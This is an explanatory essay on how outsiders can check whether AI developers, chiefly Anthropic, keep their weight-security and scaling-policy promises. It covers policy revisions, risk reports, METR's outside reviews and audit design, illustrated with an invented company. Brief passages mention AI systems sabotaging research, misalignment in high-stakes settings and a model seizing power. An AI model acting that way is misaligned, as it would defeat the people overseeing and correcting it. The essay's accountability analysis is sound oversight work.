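The state laws mostly require a developer to keep promises it wrote itself, and many other promises are not backed by any law. In both cases, someone outside the company has to work out whether it kept them. Public documents are enough for much of this work, if the observer reads the right version of each promise and keeps track of dates.

### An observer's procedure

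Suppose that Tarnwick, the invented company, has promised to reach SL3 before it continues training any model that passes its virus test. To judge whether it complied, an outsider would:

1. find the exact wording in force on the relevant date, including footnotes and definitions
2. establish whether the model had met the trigger by then
3. look for evidence of the security that the wording required
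4. compare the dates of the trigger, the security upgrade, the training and the release
5. check whether the company changed the wording beforehand

A developer's current policy is often the wrong one to judge its past decisions by. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them between February and July 2026, so anyone who judges a 2025 decision by the latest version will probably get it wrong. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website. In mid-2026 it also had marked-up comparisons there for several small revisions, but not for the large rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026.

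Companies usually decide for themselves whether a model has met a trigger. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Outsiders can record Anthropic's conclusion and the doubts it reported, but they can't repeat the assessment.

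News reports can help outsiders judge compliance, but they may leave out details needed to do so. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. An observer would need to know which part before concluding anything about the security of the weights.

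Comparing dates can reveal a breach that a developer's true statement leaves out. As in the earlier example, Tarnwick could train a dangerous model for 20 days without SL3 and still truthfully announce on release day that the model has SL3 protection.

### What each source can show

| Source | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card, which a developer publishes with a new model | How the model did in tests for dangerous abilities, and sometimes when staff began using it | How well the company guarded the weights during training |
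| Risk report | Why the company went ahead, and how it describes its protections | Whether those protections work |
| Legal disclosure | Which framework the company has to follow, and how it justified any change | Whether it follows the framework, or whether anyone has stolen a model without causing injury |
| Incident report | One failure, with a date | Failures that nobody noticed or disclosed |
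| Staff report | Warnings and missed deadlines inside the company | The whole picture, since one employee sees only part of it |
| Audit or outside review | Whether someone else agrees with the company | Anything the auditor didn't examine |

Risk reports can reveal lapses that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each report to discuss noteworthy departures from the practices described in the previous one. The Next Web reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that the company raised its rating for its models' smaller hazards from "very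 low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

The lapse concerned filters against misuse, but a gap in weight security could stay hidden in the same way. Risk Reports can be six months apart, and each may describe Anthropic's protections as they were up to 30 days before publication. If a weakness appears the day after the date a report describes, the public might not read about it for seven months. A judgment that a company has kept its promise may therefore be overturned by the next report.

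Employees may learn of a breach before outsiders do. Anthropic lets them report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the company confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, so an employee who thinks the board has ignored a problem can speak publicly, within the limits of confidentiality.

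### Working through the change of May 14, 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard in the same month that it activated the standard for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company activated ASL-3. Its main text lists "internal employees" among the attackers that the standard covers, but a footnote excludes "sophisticated" and "state-compromised" insiders. The policy defines sophisticated insiders as those who have continuous access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covers basic insiders, defined as those without access to these systems.

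The two definitions overlap. An employee who could request access but hasn't yet done so seems to count as both basic and sophisticated, so an outsider can't tell whether the standard covers that person. Under the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settles unintended ambiguities like this.

**The trigger.** Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and under its policy that was enough for the requirement to apply.

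Anthropic's activation report describes its controls but gives no results from simulated thefts, so an outsider can't tell whether they would have stopped a criminal group.

Anthropic announced the protections when it released the model, but the public record doesn't show when a checkpoint first became capable enough to need them, or how well the company was guarding the weights at that point.

The previous version had taken effect on March 31, only 44 days before, and explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A researcher with access to the weights who decided to steal them for money would apparently have been covered in April, but was not when the standard came into use.

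Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. For biological and similar weapons, it argued that jailbreaks were more likely than theft and that few employees could steal a model, although a single employee could publish the weights for everyone. For automated AI research, it argued that the main danger was sabotage by the AI systems themselves, which doesn't generally require stealing the weights.

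The argument about sabotage doesn't seem to explain why only insiders should be left out. If theft hardly mattered for models that automate research, that would be a reason to drop most of the protection against thieves that the policy required for them.

The wording also drew criticism, including Habryka's estimate on LessWrong that it excluded at least 2,000 people. Anthropic's website called the change "a minor revision". The change was short, but its effect was not minor if that estimate is even roughly right.

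The timing is harder to interpret. Anthropic may always have regarded these insiders as outside the standard and clarified the text before having to apply it. The change log's statement that the old version "explicitly" excluded only one group fits this explanation. Or staff may have found that the company couldn't meet the March wording in time. The public documents would look much the same in both cases.

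An outsider could reasonably conclude that Anthropic disclosed the change and explained why it made it. They could also conclude that the company didn't break the insider requirement at activation, because it had already removed most of that requirement. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the March version. The company could have settled most of the argument by stating whether its defences met that version on May 13.

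In the policy then in force, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. The current version lets Anthropic publish a change on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object.

### What the ratings measure

Several groups score AI companies on safety. The most detailed scores for written policies come from Stelling and colleagues, who were working at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. They assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company on each criterion, they published a score, the passages it was based on and a suggestion for improvement.

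Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting what their competitors already do.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practice on each criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks, including by securing models | 21% | 54% |
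| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Numerical thresholds belong mostly in the last row. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state how much risk it would accept, then pair a measurable capability level with a measurable level of protection that keeps the risk within that limit. For example, Tarnwick could promise that once a model passes the virus test, criminals will have at most a 0.2% chance per year of stealing its weights. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that doesn't state its tolerance has no published basis for showing that SL2 or ASL-3 is strict enough.

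These scores measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its documents say, and that they mainly assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Tarnwick could score highly even if it kept an unprotected copy of its weights on a research server.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a broader AI Safety Index, which Stelling and colleagues describe as having 33 indicators in six domains. They say that the index and AI Lab Watch, another project that scores AI companies, cover many safety practices beyond the written frameworks. Both projects therefore grade a mixture of companies' promises and conduct.

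A broad rating is closer to what an observer wants to know, but it can only include conduct that somebody has disclosed. It can also hide a serious weakness. If an index gave six domains equal weight, a company could score zero in one and still get 83% overall. The security of model weights might be only a small part of one domain.

Ratings based on frameworks and ratings based on conduct would also reflect different events. Someone who reads frameworks carefully would catch the May 2025 change to the ASL-3 footnote but miss the Cathedral intrusion, since no document changed. Someone rating conduct might do the reverse. Neither kind of rating establishes whether a company was keeping a particular promise on a particular day, so ratings are more useful for choosing which promises to investigate.

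Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They argue that outsiders need change logs that give reasons to tell a sensible revision from a retreat. The ASL-3 case, in which Anthropic published both a log and its reasons, suggests that even this may not be enough.

### Outside review of Anthropic's reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions keep readers from meaningfully judging whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term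 Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this description. The Trust can also request a review of any report, but that review may be private.

This rule has two gaps for weight security. First, as with Anthropic's promises to delay, a model's ability to design new biological weapons would not be enough to trigger it. Second, a report that contained little evidence to begin with would have little to redact. METR faced a related problem when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 report. The section relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any specific redactions, and METR didn't assess whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

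Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust has to approve them. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Reviewers need experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Requiring that makes sense for most of a Risk Report, but it doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a state could get into a data centre. Anthropic may divide a report among reviewers with different expertise, so it could add a security specialist.

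Reviewers get a version of Anthropic's report with only the redactions that the law requires or that Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. At least 200 employees get the complete report. The public version can also leave out trade secrets, personal information and details that could help someone cause harm, but Anthropic has to disclose each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. The reviewers comment on whether the redactions are justified and whether they hide anything important to a disagreement. They can't reveal confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

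The timing of outside review limits what it can prevent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a report before sending it to the board and the Trust. Reviewers get the report within a week of that approval, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. More than a month after the company has gone ahead, a reviewer could therefore conclude that it should not have. Anthropic says it will work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this.

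About once a year, Anthropic also has an outside party assess whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The assessment doesn't cover outcomes, so the reviewer could confirm that the right people approved a report on time even if the security measures in it didn't work.

### What METR's reviews have found

An outside reviewer can disagree with Anthropic in public, as METR did in May 2026. METR found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample in the staff survey and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

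Its later reviews covered the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic did neither, and their conclusions didn't change after it saw the draft. They worked only from the internal report. According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses weight security in the part they reviewed, as one way to block harmful actions by models, but reading a description of a defence is very different from testing it.

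METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A company that doesn't notice it has crossed a threshold that triggers a security condition may never check whether its security is good enough.

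These reviews are evidence that outside scrutiny can work, but none of them tested whether someone could steal the weights, so they don't show that Anthropic meets any particular security level.

### The secrecy problem

A developer can't publish everything an observer would want to see, because some of it, such as a map of the servers that hold the weights or a list of recently found weaknesses, would be very useful to a thief. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for keeping safety information private. The other is that some of the information is commercially sensitive.

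Observers should not accept a reason for withholding one kind of information as a reason for withholding another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern may justify withholding a training method, but not the fact that testers copied a dummy weights file.

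#### Vetted auditors

A developer can address the problem by letting a few trusted outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require it to redact some sensitive details. METR can disclose that Anthropic has required redactions, and whether the missing material affected its conclusions.

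How much an auditor's approval is worth depends on how often the auditor would also approve a company that had failed. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Tarnwick is at SL3, and then hears someone confirm it:

| Who confirms it | Chance of confirming if it's true | Chance of confirming if it's false | Outsider's new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tarnwick itself | 99% | 90% | 52% |
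| An auditor that depends on Tarnwick's fees | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| An independent auditor with full access | 95% | 10% | 90% |

The percentages in the middle columns are invented. The new estimate is the chance of a true confirmation divided by the chance of any confirmation, so for the independent auditor it is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10). An admission is much more informative than a reassurance. If Tarnwick said it had *not* reached SL3, the same method would lower the outsider's estimate from 50% to 9%.

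Critics doubt that METR belongs in the bottom row. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

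METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic does. METR is also funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. METR can tell the public about a problem but can't order Anthropic to stop a training run.

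Auditors are also targets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive in either case, but an auditor with detailed notes on several companies' defences would be well worth attacking. To limit leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to the most sensitive projects by codename. For a security audit, leaving the notes and the weights on the company's own machines would be safer still.

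#### Government testers

Governments can offer intelligence about attackers and experience in keeping such information secret, both of which private auditors lack. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic protections. It also expected to share test details with the government if it continued training a model without releasing it to the public.

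A government test could be the best evidence that a company can resist attacks by a foreign state. But if the results were classified, the public might learn almost nothing from it. The government may also want the company to succeed for military or economic reasons, or want its own access to the weights. Its approval would be more convincing if a separate agency did the testing and published at least whether the company had passed.

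#### Published summaries

A company can publish what a test established without explaining how to repeat it. A useful summary for Tarnwick would give:

- the version of the promise and the security level tested
- the testers' budget, the time they had and how far they got
- whether the test covered every copy of the weights, including those at hosting companies
- the date of the test, and the events that would make it out of date

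If the testers succeeded, Tarnwick could wait to publish until it had closed the gap. It should still give the date the gap opened, or outsiders won't know how long the weights were exposed.

A summary on its own belongs in the top row of the table because the company wrote it. It becomes much stronger if an independent auditor has checked it against the full evidence and signed it. An audited summary seems the best answer to the secrecy problem, since it gives the public a claim they can hold someone to and reveals little to an attacker.

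Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it may be too early to talk about auditing, because companies rarely make safety claims that are structured clearly enough to verify or disprove. Cotra is mainly concerned with the risk of people losing control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Protection against theft is easier to test than whether a future model would seize power, because a company can hire a team to try to steal a file.

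### Kept, broken or impossible to check

One well-documented failure is enough to show that a company broke a commitment. To conclude that the company kept it, an observer needs evidence that the wording applied, the trigger was met, the required security was in place by the right date, and the company hadn't weakened the commitment so that it could comply. If the trigger was never met, the company hasn't broken the commitment, but it also hasn't shown that it would keep it.

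Anthropic's own record includes a range of cases. Some of them are goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it doesn't treat as firm commitments:

| Promise or goal | What happened | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test models every three months (2024) | Anthropic reported finishing one round three days late | Broken, with little harm |
| Finish a report on data retention by April 1, 2026, then set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't | It reported finishing on March 29, and announced on May 5 that it would set no new goal | Kept, though only Anthropic can confirm the internal report |
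| List the components and costs of a highly isolated research environment by May 15, 2026 | On May 5, it moved the date to September 30, and later reported broadly achieving the goal | Changed before it was due |
| Protect weights against most non-state attackers under ASL-3 (2025) | It described its controls but published no results from simulated thefts | Impossible to check from outside |

The isolated environment shows why old versions of goals matter. Anthropic archives its former goals with their original dates, so anyone can see that it moved this deadline ten days before the work was due. The company said it had put other security work first, which may well have been the right decision. It also acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security included in the original project. Someone who saw only the final status, "Completed", would not know about the moved deadline or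 the lack of focus on physical security.

A commitment can be impossible to check because the evidence is secret or because the wording is vague. Secrecy is the easier problem because a vetted auditor can examine the evidence, but access doesn't settle what a vague commitment requires. OpenAI's framework, for instance, didn't make clear when the company's duty to halt work on a Critical model began, so people with complete access to the company could still disagree about whether its 2026 pause complied. Similarly, if Tarnwick promises only "appropriate" security, an auditor can't determine whether it has complied, even with full access.
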